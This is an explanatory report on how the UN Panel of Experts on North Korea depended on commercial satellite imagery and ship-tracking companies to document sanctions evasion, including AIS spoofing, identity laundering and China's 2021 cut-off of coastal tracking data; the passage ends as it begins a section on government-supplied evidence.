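# How Sanctions Monitoring Depends on Western Satellite and Ship-Tracking Companies

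## How UN sanctions on North Korea were monitored

The United Nations Security Council has had sanctions on North Korea since 2006, the year of the country's first nuclear test. From 2009 to 2024, a small group of specialists called the UN Panel of Experts (the Panel) investigated who was breaking them and how. The Panel had no satellites or ship-tracking receivers, so for satellite images and ship-tracking data it relied on commercial companies, most of them Western, and on whatever governments and private research groups chose to share.

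### What the sanctions forbid

Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs counts ten sanctions resolutions that the UN Security Council adopted between October 2006 and December 2017 in response to six nuclear tests and repeated missile and rocket launches. All ten passed unanimously and bind every UN member. Their central measures ban North Korea's nuclear and ballistic missile work and arms trade with the country in either direction.

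The later resolutions target the money and fuel behind the weapons. The Panel's slides, published with the 1718 Committee's *Chair's statement* (2023), list the restrictions. North Korea may not export coal, iron ore, seafood or textiles, or send its citizens to work abroad. It may not import luxury goods, new helicopters, or more than 500,000 barrels of refined oil in any twelve months. Ships may not pass cargo to or from North Korean vessels at sea, a practice known as ship-to-ship transfer. In late 2023, the UN blacklist also named 80 people, 75 organisations and 59 ships.

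The oil cap shows why monitoring is hard. A small coastal tanker might hold 20,000 barrels, so the legal limit is about 25 full cargoes a year. Because illegal deliveries go unreported, monitors must count tankers and estimate how full each one was to tell whether North Korea has exceeded the cap. Transfers between ships in open water also hide where the oil came from. The UN Panel of Experts' *Report of the Panel of Experts established pursuant to resolution 1874 (2009)* (2019) described a "massive increase" in such transfers of oil and coal, which in the Panel's view made the newest sanctions ineffective.

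### The Committee and the Panel

Two bodies with very different jobs oversaw these rules. The 1718 Committee, named after the first major sanctions resolution, includes all 15 Security Council members. It publishes guidance on what the rules mean, decides on additions to the blacklist and grants exemptions for humanitarian aid. It granted 99 exemptions between 2018 and early 2024, according to its *Chair's statement* (2024). Its member governments obstruct each other. The United States told the UN Security Council's *9912th meeting* (2025) that the Committee had not updated its list of ships since 2018, and blamed Russia and China.

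The Panel carried out the investigations. The Council created it in resolution 1874, after North Korea's second nuclear test, and it worked from 12 June 2009. The UN secretary-general appointed its eight members, according to the Arms Control Association's *Russia Ends North Korean Sanctions Panel*. Experts on such UN panels serve in a personal capacity, as consultants rather than UN staff. *A Primer on Subsidiary Bodies of Sanctions Committees* (Kapoor, 2024) explains that the UN hires them this way to protect their independence.

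In practice, the Panel's independence was partial. Stephanie Kleine-Ahlbrandt, its finance expert from 2015 to 2019, told Wit in *Insights From the UN Panel of Experts on North Korea* that some of her colleagues were on loan from their own governments, and that several states, including the United States and China, tried to bring the Panel's members into line with national policy. Disagreements among the experts sometimes appeared in the Panel's reports. When North Korea fired two projectiles in March 2021, the Panel reported that they were a new type of ballistic missile, but noted in a footnote that two experts thought their nature was unclear.

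The Panel's mandate was to gather and analyse information, report on it twice a year and recommend action. A case might begin with a tip from a government, a news story or something odd in a satellite image. The experts then wrote to the people and states involved to ask for an explanation, and looked for other sources to confirm or contradict what they had. Their findings stayed confidential until publication, and the Committee discussed each report before it went to the Council. In 2021, the Committee received the midterm report on 3 August and the Council published it about five weeks later, on 8 September. It had 261 pages, with about 50 pages of main text followed by annexes of images, letters and records.

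The Panel could not subpoena companies, board ships or fine anyone. Its only real means of pressure was publicity, and the clearest example is SWIFT, the Belgian company that carries payment messages between the world's banks. Several North Korean banks on the UN blacklist were still using its network. According to Kleine-Ahlbrandt, the Panel spent a long time asking SWIFT to cut them off, without success, so it described the case in its 2017 report. After press coverage, SWIFT cut off the banks, and Belgium withdrew its permission for the company to take their fees.

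The Panel of Experts could only publish its findings, so it needed evidence that would convince people who would rather not act on it. Resolution 2397, the last of the ten sanctions resolutions on North Korea, requires a state to seize and inspect a ship in its ports if the state has reasonable grounds to believe the ship carried banned cargo. A Panel report with dated images and a reconstructed voyage could also give a state those grounds.

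### How the Panel ended

The Panel needed the Security Council to keep renewing its mandate, so a veto could end it. According to the United Nations account of the Council's meeting on 28 March 2024, the American representative said the Council had renewed the mandate unanimously for 14 years. The draft resolution put to a vote that day (UN Security Council, 2024) would have extended it again and asked for two more reports, one by August 2024 and one by February 2025. Thirteen members voted in favour, China abstained, and Russia, a permanent member, vetoed it. Russia accused the Panel of recycling biased Western information. Western governments answered that Russia was itself buying North Korean arms and wanted no one to document it. The mandate expired on 30 April 2024.

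The sanctions have no expiry date, so they remained in force after the Panel ended. Lifting them would take a new resolution, which the United States, Britain or France could veto. The 1718 Committee also still exists, but Security Council Report's *DPRK (North Korea)* (2026) found that it had no chair in August 2026 because Council members could not agree on how to share out such posts. No UN body has replaced the Panel, but eleven states have formed their own monitoring team outside the UN.

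### Why the evidence came from a distance

North Korea admits no inspectors. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN's nuclear inspectorate, has had nobody in the country since 2009, and North Korea restricted its earlier visits. The UN Panel of Experts (2023) described a September 1992 visit to a building at Yongbyon, the main nuclear complex, where the agency suspected North Korea of storing waste from undeclared plutonium work. The inspectors got inside but could not take samples or photographs because, their hosts said, it was a military site. North Korea refused the agency's repeated requests for further access.

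In May 2018 North Korea blew up tunnels at Punggye-ri, the mountain site of all six of its nuclear tests, in front of foreign journalists. No international inspectors were present (UN Panel of Experts, 2022), so nobody independent could check how thorough the demolition was. After the pandemic shut the border, most of the remaining diplomats and all the international aid staff left.

That left the UN Panel of Experts to seek information by letter, and most of its letters went unanswered. In its 2021 midterm report, formally titled *Note by the President of the Security Council*, the Panel put states' response rate to its enquiries at less than 50 per cent. Companies and individuals answered even less often. All 193 UN members also had to report to the Council on how they were carrying out resolution 2397, but only 66 had done so by July 2021. In January 2023 the Panel still counted 66 reports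 on the clause about sending North Korean workers home.

Even when the Panel received a reply, it could not always verify it. In 2021 it asked China about 11 scientific papers that Chinese and North Korean institutions had published together, in fields with possible uses in missile design. China answered that no prohibited cooperation existed and asked the Panel to send future inquiries to its UN mission instead of the universities. The Panel could publish the answer in an annex but had no means of checking it on site. To see buildings inside North Korea and ships at sea, it had to buy or borrow satellite images.

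### What a satellite image can show

Commercial satellites produce two main kinds of image. Optical images record reflected sunlight, as an ordinary camera does. They are fairly easy to interpret but can't be taken at night or through cloud. Radar satellites work in both conditions because they send down microwave pulses and record the echoes. A steel ship on calm water returns a strong echo and stands out. But radar images are grainy and have no natural colour, and identifying a bright patch takes training.

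Resolution, in the imaging sense, is the width of ground that one pixel covers. A smaller number means more detail. Take a ship 100 metres long:

| Resolution | Pixels along the ship | What an analyst can usually recognise |
|---|---|---|
| 10 m | 10 | A vessel is present; its rough length and, with a wake, its heading |
| 3 m | 33 | The outline of the hull, two ships lying side by side, sometimes the broad type |
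| 0.3 m | 333 | Hatches, cranes, deck pipes and the shape of the superstructure |

The difference is bigger than the middle column suggests, because finer resolution adds pixels across the ship's width as well as along its length. If the ship is 16 metres wide, it covers about 16 pixels at 10 m, 180 at 3 m and nearly 18,000 at 0.3 m. The same applies on land. In 2021 the Panel reported a new circular structure, 3.5 metres across, beside a reactor at Yongbyon. One government thought it might be a shaft. The structure is about 12 pixels wide at 0.3 m resolution but only about one at 3 m, which is too few to show that it is circular.

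Even the sharpest commercial image rarely shows a ship's name, because the lettering is small and on the side of the hull, so analysts identify the ship by its features. James Byrne, head of the Open Source Centre, a British research group, told the UN Security Council in May 2025 that analysts lay high-resolution images over data from AIS (the radio signal by which ships broadcast their identity and position) and measure the vessel in the picture to match it with a known one. He said the Panel had worked in much the same way.

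The revisit rate, which is how often a satellite or fleet of satellites can photograph the same place, matters as much as the sharpness of the images. Construction is slow enough to follow with occasional images. In its 2022 midterm report, the UN Panel of Experts tracked work on one tunnel at Punggye-ri in dated images: fresh vehicle tracks by 22 February, a new building by 6 March, a possible new entrance on 21 March, heaps of excavated soil on 31 March and cables at the entrance by 4 May. A week without images would have made little difference. But two tankers can meet, transfer oil and separate within hours, so a satellite that passes the next morning would miss the transfer.

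A customer can order a new satellite image of a chosen place, which the industry calls tasking, or buy an existing one from the archive. Tasking requires knowing in advance where to look, while the archive lets an investigator see a place before anyone was suspicious, if a satellite happened to photograph it then. The Panel used the archive this way for the suspected waste building in Yongbyon. A research group had reported digging there in April 2016, and the Panel confirmed the claim in its 2023 report with an image taken nearly seven years earlier, on 11 April 2016.

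Even the sharpest satellite images cannot show what is happening inside a building. At Kangson, near Pyongyang, where North Korea was suspected of secretly enriching uranium, the Panel's images from 2021 showed vehicles coming and going, but the Panel wrote that it could not confirm what the building was for. At Yongbyon that year, the best clue was smoke from the plant that supplies steam to the plutonium laboratory. The plant had been running for about as long as a round of plutonium extraction takes. The IAEA's director general reported the match but said the agency could not confirm that extraction was under way.

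## Who supplied the satellite images in the Panel's reports

Two American companies, Planet Labs and Maxar, took satellite images that the Panel used in its last report, dated 7 March 2024. Planet Labs photographed water flowing out of a reactor at Yongbyon on 17 December 2023. Maxar photographed missile launch sites, and the report credits those images to "Maxar, annotated by the Panel". Planet's large fleet of small satellites photographs most of the Earth's land every day. Maxar, whose imaging business took the name Vantor in 2025, has a few large satellites that take much sharper pictures.

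The credits show that the Panel used these companies' images, but not whether it depended on them or how much of its imagery came from each company.

### Four kinds of dependence

The Panel depended on a company, government or UN office for a finding if that body could have refused to help and the Panel could not have reached and published the finding in time without it. By this definition, if three companies had been willing to supply images of the reactor from the same week, the Panel would not have depended on any one of them. It would still have depended on the three as a group, which matters if they all answer to the same government.

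The Panel could meet a refusal at four points:

- Collection: somebody has to own a satellite and photograph the place.
- Access: somebody has to sell, lend or give the Panel the image.
- Interpretation: somebody has to work out what the image shows.
- Publication: whoever holds the rights to the image has to let the Panel print it, and the UN has to release the report.

Different bodies can control access to a satellite image and its publication. A government might show the experts a secret photograph but forbid them to print it. Or it might give the Panel a finished map to publish but withhold the photograph behind it, so the Panel cannot check the map's conclusion. Several maps and tables in the Panel's reports came from an unnamed "Member State" in this way.

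The Panel depended completely on others to collect images, since neither it nor the UN had an imaging satellite. Money could not fully make up for this. If no satellite passed over the reactor on 17 December 2023, or if cloud covered the site, there is no picture from that day to buy.

The Panel had more control over interpretation. "Annotated by the Panel" means that Maxar supplied the photograph and the experts added the labels. Most readers would see only roofs, roads and bare ground in an unlabelled image of a missile site, so much of the finding depends on the labels. Because the image is sold commercially, a sceptical government can buy it and dispute the labels.

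### The reactor at Yongbyon

Yongbyon has a small Soviet-supplied research reactor from the 1960s and two larger reactors. The older of the larger two, rated at 5 megawatts of electricity, is the source of North Korea's weapons plutonium. The newer one is a light water reactor, which is cooled by ordinary water. These two reactors release their cooling water at separate points, so an analyst who sees water pouring into the river can tell which one it came from.

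On 21 December 2023 the IAEA's director general, Rafael Grossi, said the agency had observed a strong outflow of water from the new reactor's cooling system since mid-October. More recently the water had been warm, which Grossi took as a sign that the reactor had reached criticality, the point at which a nuclear chain reaction sustains itself. He said the agency could not confirm this without access to the site.

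Planet Labs had taken the image in the Panel's report four days earlier. With it, the Panel could check part of Grossi's account for itself and show readers the discharge. But a picture of flowing water is only the first step towards showing that a reactor is making plutonium:

| Claim about the reactor | Evidence that would support it |
|---|---|
| Its cooling pumps are running | An ordinary optical image of water at its outlet |
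| The plant is giving off heat | The water's temperature, for example from a thermal infrared image |
| The heat comes from a chain reaction | Heat that lasts longer than tests would explain, or measurements on site |
| It is producing plutonium in quantity | Its power level over many months, and details of its fuel |

An optical image supports the first claim. In winter, it may give weak evidence for the second if it shows melted ice around the outlet, but it does not record temperature.

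Other analysts drew a more cautious conclusion from the same kind of picture. *Yongbyon Nuclear Scientific Research Center* (2024), by 38 North, a Washington-based group that studies North Korea, includes a Planet image from 26 April 2024 that shows water at the new reactor's outlet and none at the old one's. The flow had been stopping and starting for a long time, which 38 North thought looked like testing before the reactor entered service. In such tests, engineers run the plant at its design temperature, pressure and flow without a nuclear reaction, and stop for repairs when something leaks or breaks. 38 North expected the process to be slow because North Korea had never built a light water reactor.

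This makes warm water weaker evidence of a working reactor, because a plant being tested at its design temperature might also discharge warm water. Grossi could still be right, since he was describing an earlier period and may have had other evidence. 38 North wrote that judging more precisely how close the reactor was to full capacity would require infrared imagery.

The Panel also had an assessment from a Member State. Some governments have infrared sensors and intelligence sources that no company sells, so a government could add information missing from the Planet image. But when the government is anonymous and its evidence is secret, readers cannot tell whether it used such sources or relied on the same commercial images.

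Agreement between analysts is weaker evidence when they rely on the same images. Suppose three analysts each misjudge this kind of site one time in ten. If their mistakes are unrelated, all three will be wrong only one time in a thousand. If they are all looking at the same plume of water in the same company's images, all three could be wrong as often as one time in ten. The IAEA also uses commercial imagery, so its statement and the Panel's picture were not necessarily independent.

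The Panel therefore had good evidence that water was flowing from the new reactor, and anyone who bought the image could check that evidence. But the Panel had to rely much more on the judgement of the IAEA and governments to say that the reactor had started up.

### How the UN paid for images

The Panel analysed satellite images itself and got at least some of them through subscriptions that the UN had bought from companies. The UN General Assembly's *Proposed programme budget for 2024* (2023) describes the Panel's missile work in 2022 and mentions information from Member States and the Panel's "own analysis of satellite imagery made available through the United Nations-procured databases".

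The word "databases" suggests that the experts mostly searched existing images, and the budget does not mention tasking satellites to take new ones. Archived images are more useful for monitoring a fixed site such as Yongbyon than for spotting a brief meeting between tankers.

The pandemic made these subscriptions more important. According to the lessons learned section of the budget, travel restrictions had forced the Panel to change how it gathered information, and it would keep using databases and subscriptions for research. The Panel carried out 10 fact-finding missions in 2022 and planned 20 for each of the next two years.

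What the images cost is unknown, because the budget has no separate line for them. For 2024, the Panel's request was:

| Item | Amount |
|---|---|
| Fees for the eight experts | $1,701,700 |
| Pay and benefits for six UN support staff | $960,100 |
| Rent, vehicles, communications, IT, other supplies and services | $584,600 |
| Experts' travel | $144,200 |
| Staff travel | $17,300 |
| Total | $3,407,900 |

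If the Panel paid for imagery itself, the money probably came from the $584,600 line, about 17 per cent of the total. That line also covered office space, so the Panel could have spent only part of it on images. This limit may be wrong, however, because another part of the UN may have held the contracts and paid for them. The UN General Assembly document describes subscriptions "procured by the United Nations" as a resource for its sanctions panels and similar missions in general.

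Judging by its travel budget, the North Korea Panel planned to do far more of its work from a desk than the UN's Panel of Experts on Sudan. The Sudan panel requested $235,000 for travel for its five members, or $47,000 each, while the North Korea Panel requested about $18,000 per expert. The North Korea Panel's figure for rent, IT and other services was higher, at about $73,000 per expert compared with $10,000 for the Sudan panel. New York office rents may explain much of that gap, so it is not a measure of spending on satellite images.

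The Panel was funded from the UN's regular budget, to which all member states contribute. The budget document lists voluntary donations for every mission that expected them in 2023 or 2024, and it lists none for the Panel. A Western government therefore probably was not paying for the Panel's subscriptions through a donation to its budget, although governments could still give it images directly. If the regular budget covered the subscriptions, China and Russia were helping to pay for American satellite images of North Korea.

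The Panel could get satellite images only if companies were willing to sell them, UN officials bought the subscriptions, and the General Assembly approved the money. Because the UN owned the contracts, the Panel had some protection from pressure by individual donors, but none if a company stopped selling or a government ordered it to stop.

### The UN's own image analysts

The Panel could also get help from the UN's geospatial office, which makes maps and analyses satellite images for the Security Council and its expert panels. The office could reduce the Panel's need for outsiders to interpret images, but it still relied on satellites run by others to collect them.

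On its web page, the United Nations' *Security Council* lists the pages in panels' final reports since 2012 that include the office's work. Those for North Korea are:

| Final report | Pages with the office's work |
|---|---|
| 2012 | 6 |
| 2013 | 4 |
| 2014 | 4 |
| 2015 | 7 |
| 2016 | 8 |
| 2017 | 10 |
| 2018 | none listed |
| 2019 | 6 |
| 2020 to 2023 | none listed |
| 2024 | 2 |

Of the 47 pages on the list, 45 come from reports published between 2012 and 2019. The other two, pages 11 and 121, are from 2024, and neither is about Yongbyon. The list includes none of the 419 pages of the UN Panel of Experts' final report of March 2021.

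The office was still helping other panels. For 2020 to 2023, the United Nations lists 32 pages of the office's work in reports on Yemen, and more in reports on Libya and Somalia. The most likely explanation is that the North Korea experts had begun to search and label images themselves, which fits both the credit on the Maxar images and the budget's description of their work in 2022. The list may also be incomplete. It counts maps as well as satellite images, so it cannot show whether the Panel changed its commercial suppliers.

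If the experts did take over the work, the Panel came to depend less on the UN's analysts and more on the skills of whoever was serving on it. It had only eight experts, who also had to cover finance, shipping and weapons technology. The budget lists their six support staff by grade and describes their tasks as substantive, administrative and security support, but does not identify any of them as an image analyst.

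### Permission to publish

A company that supplies a satellite image normally keeps the copyright, and its licence determines how the customer may use the image, including whether they may publish it. The right to publish mattered to the Panel as much as access, because publicity was its main means of pressure. An image it could study but not publish might have helped it decide where to look next, but would have done little to persuade a doubtful government.

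Some licences allow broad reuse. The Planet image that 38 North published in 2024 carries a Creative Commons licence, a standard public permission. Anyone may republish the picture without asking, provided they credit Planet, do not use it commercially and release any adapted version on the same terms. Planet cannot withdraw this permission from anyone who keeps to those terms, though it could refuse to release its next image of the reactor.

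The Panel also needed permission from the UN side, so a company's licence did not guarantee that an image would reach the public. The draft resolution that the United States put to the UN Security Council in March 2024, which Russia vetoed, described the Panel as "under the direction of" the 1718 Committee, whose members included China and Russia. The draft also referred to methodological standards for reports by sanctions monitors.

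The UN Security Council's 1718 Committee (2024) announced at a briefing for UN members on 20 March 2024 that the Panel's last report had just been published, 13 days after the date on its cover.

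## How ship tracking works and who sells the data

A satellite image shows a ship at only one moment, so the Panel used signals from the automatic identification system (AIS) to find out where ships had come from and where they went next. The system exists to prevent collisions, according to The Record's *Are China’s new privacy laws scuppering access to ship positioning systems?* Its designers could assume that crews wanted other ships to see them, so AIS cannot check whether a broadcast is true.

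### What a ship broadcasts

An international safety convention requires AIS transmitters on ships of at least 300 gross tonnage that sail between countries. A moving ship sends its position, speed and course every few seconds, and a ship at anchor does so every three minutes. The transmitter also sends a longer message about every six minutes with the ship's name, type, size, destination and draught (how deep the hull sits in the water). The draught is a clue to whether the ship is loaded.

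Every message includes a nine-digit radio number, the MMSI (maritime mobile service identity). Its first three digits stand for a country, so the number normally changes when the ship changes flag. The longer message also includes the seven-digit IMO number, named after the International Maritime Organization, the UN's shipping agency. This number stays with the hull for life, even if the ship is renamed.

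A crew that wants to deceive can change any of this:

| Information | Where the transmitter gets it | How a crew can falsify it |
|---|---|---|
| Position, speed, course | A satellite navigation receiver | Feed false positions to the transmitter |
| MMSI, IMO number, name, type, size | Settings that an installer enters | Enter another ship's details |
| Destination, draught | The crew, on each voyage | Type in anything |

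In March 2023 the tanker Shundlli gave its destination as Dalian, China. The UN Panel of Experts found that it instead turned east towards North Korean waters and stopped transmitting on or around 21 March.

Governments do not always accept that ships can easily broadcast a false identity. In 2021, the UN Panel of Experts asked China about a tanker, the Diamond 8, that was broadcasting as a ship called Chang Shun 8. China answered that the two vessels were of different types, so it would be difficult for them to transmit as each other. But the Panel had examples of ships whose broadcasts matched neither their real type nor their length.

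### From radio signals to a ship's history

AIS uses VHF radio, which travels little farther than the horizon. If a shore station's antenna is 100 metres above the sea and the ship's is 25 metres up, the range is about 60 kilometres. Receivers are cheap and the signal is unencrypted, so anyone on the coast can pick it up. But a company needs receivers in a country, or a supplier who has them there, to cover that country's ports well.

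Satellites can pick up AIS signals far out at sea, but they miss the most where traffic is heaviest. AIS divides each minute into 4,500 time slots across two channels, and ships within range of one another avoid using the same slot. A ship that reports every ten seconds uses six slots a minute, so about 750 such ships would fill the system. That is usually enough for one stretch of coast. But a satellite 600 kilometres up receives signals from an area about 5,000 kilometres wide, where thousands of ships may be using the same slots. Their messages overlap, and the satellite misses some of them. The seas off China are among the busiest in the world, so shore stations there are hard to replace with satellites.

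An AIS aggregator is a company that gathers signals from many receivers and sells the resulting ship histories. It removes duplicates and obvious errors, joins each ship's positions into a track, and matches the ship's identification numbers to registry records of owners, managers, flags and former names. Another company with good reception should get much the same result from these steps, but the later ones depend more on judgement.

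If a tanker stops transmitting and reappears 12 hours later, 60 nautical miles away, the direct trip at 10 knots accounts for only six of those hours. The other six are long enough to pass oil to another ship, but the gap doesn't show that this happened, because a broken transmitter or poor reception would leave the same gap. The UN Panel of Experts defined such "dark activity" as unaccounted time that *could* allow for a port call or a transfer.

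A meeting at sea is easy to infer when both ships transmit, because their tracks show them coming together, slowing down and staying close for some hours. If one ship is silent, the database shows only one vessel standing still. In September 2022, for example, the North Korean ship Kyong Song 3 met a Chinese-flagged vessel, Zhenyangxin, in North Korean waters. According to the UN Panel of Experts, only the Kyong Song 3 was transmitting, and a satellite image from a government showed the two together.

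Changes of identity are the hardest to infer. An aggregator might see one ship stop transmitting in a bay and another of the same length, with no earlier history, start transmitting there a week later. It then has to decide whether they are the same ship. Windward, an Israeli ship-tracking company, describes its method in general terms in *What’s new in the world of sanctions and the DPRK?* It combines registry records, AIS signals and satellite images to follow a vessel through changes in what it transmits, and uses models trained on thousands of cases.

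An outsider cannot repeat that last step without the same signals and models. A reader who doubts a track in a Panel report can buy another company's data and compare the positions. But a reader who wants to know why Windward treated two identities as one ship has to trust the company or hope that the Panel explained its own reasons. The Panel sometimes did so at length, with photographs and ownership records. But the main text of the UN Panel of Experts' September 2023 report mentions only "various vessel behavioural analyses and various signatures" for ten ships that had passed from Chinese to North Korean hands, and leaves the details to an annex.

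Differences in time zone can also cause errors. In 2021 the UN Panel of Experts noted that Windward gave times in US Eastern Standard Time, while satellite images and other tracking services used Universal Time, which is five hours ahead. A ship at 10 knots covers 50 nautical miles in five hours, so anyone who combined these sources without converting the times would put the ship in the wrong place.

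### The companies behind the tracks

A few companies dominate the market, and mergers have made it smaller:

| Company | Home country | Ownership changes up to 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Windward | Israel | FTV Capital, an American investment firm, bought it in 2025 |
| Kpler | Belgium | Bought MarineTraffic (Greece) and FleetMon (Germany) in 2023 |
| Spire Global | United States | Sold its commercial ship-tracking business to Kpler in 2025 but kept its satellites |
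| S&P Global | United States | Merged with IHS Markit, owner of the Sea-web ship database, in 2022 |
| Lloyd's List Intelligence | United Kingdom | Montagu, a British private equity firm, bought most of it in 2022 |

The UN Panel of Experts' midterm report of September 2021 credits Windward, IHS Markit, FleetMon and another tracking service, VesselFinder. The two reports from 2023 credit Windward most often on their ship-tracking maps, and S&P Global on several others. The supply was less varied than these names suggest. IHS Markit and S&P Global are the same ship database before and after a merger, and FleetMon now has the same owner as MarineTraffic.

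Windward says it helped with 16 cases in the Panel's March 2023 report, which mentions the company 38 times. Windward counted 26 appearances in the September report, in an announcement that ended with the line "Implement UN-Approved Technology Today". The Panel's work was clearly good advertising for the company, which gave it a reason to keep helping and to describe its own role generously.

The Panel often credited Windward, but that doesn't prove it depended on the company. S&P Global or MarineTraffic could probably have supplied a simple record of where a ship had transmitted. A judgement that two identities belonged to the same ship would have been harder to replace, because a rival's software might not have linked them.

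### The voyage of the Hung Bong 3

In its September 2023 report, the UN Panel of Experts used commercial ship-tracking data and satellite imagery to follow the Hung Bong 3, a North Korean ship, to Lianyungang on China's east coast in December 2022 and January 2023. The Panel was investigating banned exports of North Korean coal. It published a Windward track with its own annotations, a Maxar image and an image from an unnamed government.

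The AIS track identified the ship and showed where it had been while its transmitter was on. The Panel drew the rest of the voyage as dashed lines, meaning there was no AIS signal and the route between known points was assumed.

The images showed the ship without relying on its transmitter. The track makes it much easier to identify the vessel in an image, because an analyst only needs to compare it with one candidate that was heading that way, not every cargo ship in the Yellow Sea. The image also makes the route drawn as a dashed line believable.

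Neither source proves where coal was mined. For the coal's origin, the Panel relied on a government's assessment that ships were unloading North Korean coal at Lianyungang, and offered this voyage as an example.

China said the Hung Bong 3 had declared one entry into Lianyungang in January, from Nampo, North Korea's main western port, and that it had arrived "empty loaded" and left the same way. The two sides therefore agreed that the ship had been in Lianyungang but disagreed about its cargo.

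It is unusual for a cargo ship to sail to a foreign port empty and return empty, though the ship may have called for repairs or supplies. China's answer and the Panel's account could also both be true. The Panel had long reported that North Korean ships transfer coal to other vessels in Chinese waters, and a ship that did this at anchor would then enter port empty. Dated images of its open holds before and after the stop would do much to settle the question, as would the cargo papers the Panel requested from China.

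If Maxar had refused to supply its image, the Panel would still have had the government's picture, but not the one that a sceptic could buy and examine.

### Silence, false positions and borrowed names

The UN Panel of Experts wrote in 2021 that most North Korean cargo ships do not transmit AIS signals at all, and that those that do mostly send false identities. In 2023 the panel added that the coal ships that occasionally transmitted typically waited until they had unloaded. Ships carrying goods between North Korea and Russia almost always turn AIS off for all or much of the voyage, according to *Lloyd's List*.

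The UN Panel of Experts observed that North Korean ships tend to broadcast their registered identities when their cargo is legitimate. A count of voyages from AIS alone would therefore include most of the legal trade and miss much of the smuggling.

AIS is still useful for some tasks, such as keeping a list of the fleet. Voice of America, the US government broadcaster, found 160 North Korean ships on MarineTraffic that had sailed outside home waters in 2024, and judged that North Korea had acquired 81 of them illegally, according to Korea Daily's *North Korea accelerates illegal ship acquisitions to evade sanctions, replacing older fleet*. It needed no inspectors or satellite images for this. But monitors can learn little about a ship's cargo from its presence on a public map.

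Spoofing, or broadcasting a false position or identity, is more likely to mislead an investigator than a gap in transmission, because it produces a track that looks complete. On 4 April 2023 a ship database showed the tanker New Konk, under the false name F.Lonline, passing through the Taiwan Strait into the South China Sea. Satellite images showed it in Sansha Bay, on the Chinese coast, when the false positions began. A second tanker, Unica, did the same at about that time. The UN Panel of Experts had not seen ships fake their positions in this way for North Korea before.

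China told the Panel that its preliminary findings showed no record of the New Konk entering or leaving a Chinese port since 2020. This doesn't contradict the images, because a tanker can shelter in a bay for weeks without entering port.

The later images are also weaker evidence. On 21 April the Panel found a ship "of similar length" to the New Konk in waters where such tankers meet North Korean ones. The sighting fits the Panel's account, but would not identify the ship by itself, because many tankers have a similar length.

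In another case one ship took over a second ship's identity while the second was at sea. The container ship SF Bloom took on cargo at Bayuquan, in north-east China, in February 2022. Around 16 February it and the Tong Kang, a nearby Chinese ship of similar length, stopped broadcasting. From 20 February the Tong Kang broadcast as the SF Bloom and sailed south. It was anchored near Hai Phong, in Vietnam, by 3 March. An image that a government gave the UN Panel of Experts shows the real SF Bloom on 3 March at Nampo, more than 2,500 kilometres away.

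The trick worked for months. The Panel opened its investigation only after 30 July, when the SF Bloom began transmitting in North Korean waters under a new name, and it then had to reconstruct the February voyage from stored tracks and images.

The most elaborate method, which the UN Panel of Experts called identity laundering, gives a ship a whole new identity. In 2021 the Panel described the case of the tanker Hai Zhou 168, which a shipyard in Thailand had altered heavily, perhaps from 2016. In January 2019 the ship left a yard in China under a new name and IMO number, passed off as newly built, and returned to Thailand, where it traded under the new identity. That left its old identity free for another tanker, the Subblic, which the Panel had already recommended for the UN blacklist. The Subblic could broadcast the old identity, and anyone who looked up the number would find the history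 of a different ship.

Several vessels can share one such identity. At least three had used the name F. Lonline, according to Global Trade Review's *North Korea oil imports slump but illicit shipments widespread, UN says*.

Investigators had to board the Billions No. 18 to prove its identity. The UN had blacklisted the tanker in December 2017, and it then traded under false identities for nearly three years. Windward says its system enabled the UN Panel of Experts to uncover the deception, but in the main text of its report the Panel gives more weight to an inspection. A government impounded the ship in May 2021 after it entered port, and investigators found that the engine matched the Billions No. 18 and that somebody had tampered with the IMO number on the vessel. Windward may well have helped to trace the ship's history, but the engine was stronger proof of its identity.

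Inspectors can board only ships that enter a cooperative port. For other ships, the Panel needed tracks to know which images to look for, and then needed those images to check the tracks. A finding about a spoofed tanker might therefore require data from both a tracking company and an image supplier, and a refusal by either could prevent the finding. The Panel could often turn to a second seller of each kind, but most sellers were in the United States or allied countries.

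### When data from China's coast disappeared

The clearest cut in the supply of tracking data came from China, where a new Data Security Law and a Personal Information Protection Law took effect in the autumn of 2021, the latter on 1 November. The laws restrict foreign access to "important" data that bears on national security or key infrastructure, according to The Maritime Executive's *New Data Law Cuts Off Access to Chinese AIS Tracking* (2021). Ships in Chinese waters kept transmitting, but foreign companies largely stopped receiving the signals that shore stations picked up.

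9DASHLINE's *Maritime monitoring* reports that the AIS signals VesselsValue, a shipping data company, received from Chinese waters fell 93 per cent, from 15 million a day in October to 1 million in early November. Splash247's *China adds new supply chain kink by curtailing vessel tracking* gives a fall of about 90 per cent over three weeks, and a note from the International Chamber of Commerce gives about 90 per cent during November. All of these figures come from one company, VesselsValue. MarineTraffic separately confirmed the problem, but not its size. Anastassis Touros, who led its AIS network team, told Reuters that the company suddenly did not know when ships were leaving or from where.

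Nobody has published an order to cut the data. 9DASHLINE points out that neither law mentions AIS, and China gave no explanation. But according to Daily Maverick, Chinese state media reported on AIS stations in Guangdong province on 1 November and warned that intelligence drawn from the data endangered the country's economic security. Maritime Professional's *Chinese Data Law Adds to Global Shipping Disruption* (2021) reports that some Chinese providers then stopped supplying foreign companies as a direct result of the new rules. The most likely explanation is that sellers read a vague law in light of that warning and decided that foreign customers were not worth the risk. The law firm Reed Smith (2021) went further and wrote that China had blocked public access to the data.

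After the cut, the Panel could still use AIS signals to follow two cargo ships, the Toyo Haru and the Tomi Haru, to a shipyard at Shidao, on the Chinese coast, between November 2021 and January 2022. Both ships later appeared in the North Korean fleet, and Maxar images showed that the Toyo Haru had gained a crane at the yard. Satellites or the remaining shore stations must have picked up enough signals to track them. Some of the lost data may also have come back, since Reed Smith wrote in December 2021 that signals had "initially" dropped.

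It is impossible to say how many other ships the Panel missed. In 2022 it began to find vessels in the North Korean fleet with no earlier commercial AIS history, including the former Chinese cargo ships Lin Da 8 and Hum Wonsin. Most had worked China's domestic coastal routes. According to the UN Panel of Experts, such coastal ships made up about half of the ships North Korea acquired in 2022 and 80 per cent of those it acquired between January and May 2023.

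The UN Panel of Experts attributed the missing histories to ships sailing without IMO numbers or AIS signals. That may be the whole explanation, but a coastal ship whose signals reached only Chinese shore stations would also have no history in a Western database, because the stations' owners had stopped selling data abroad. China's maritime authorities could check their own stations' records to see which explanation is correct.

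## Governments and research groups as suppliers of evidence

The Panel used evidence from governments and private research groups as well as the images and data it bought. Governments could offer secret intelligence, and research groups could spend months on one smuggling network. But the research groups bought much of their data from the same companies as the Panel, and governments often did not reveal where their evidence came from.

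### Evidence from governments

The Panel's last report includes maps of the areas where tankers pass oil to one another at sea and a table of tanker voyages to North Korea. The Panel credits both to an unnamed "Member State".

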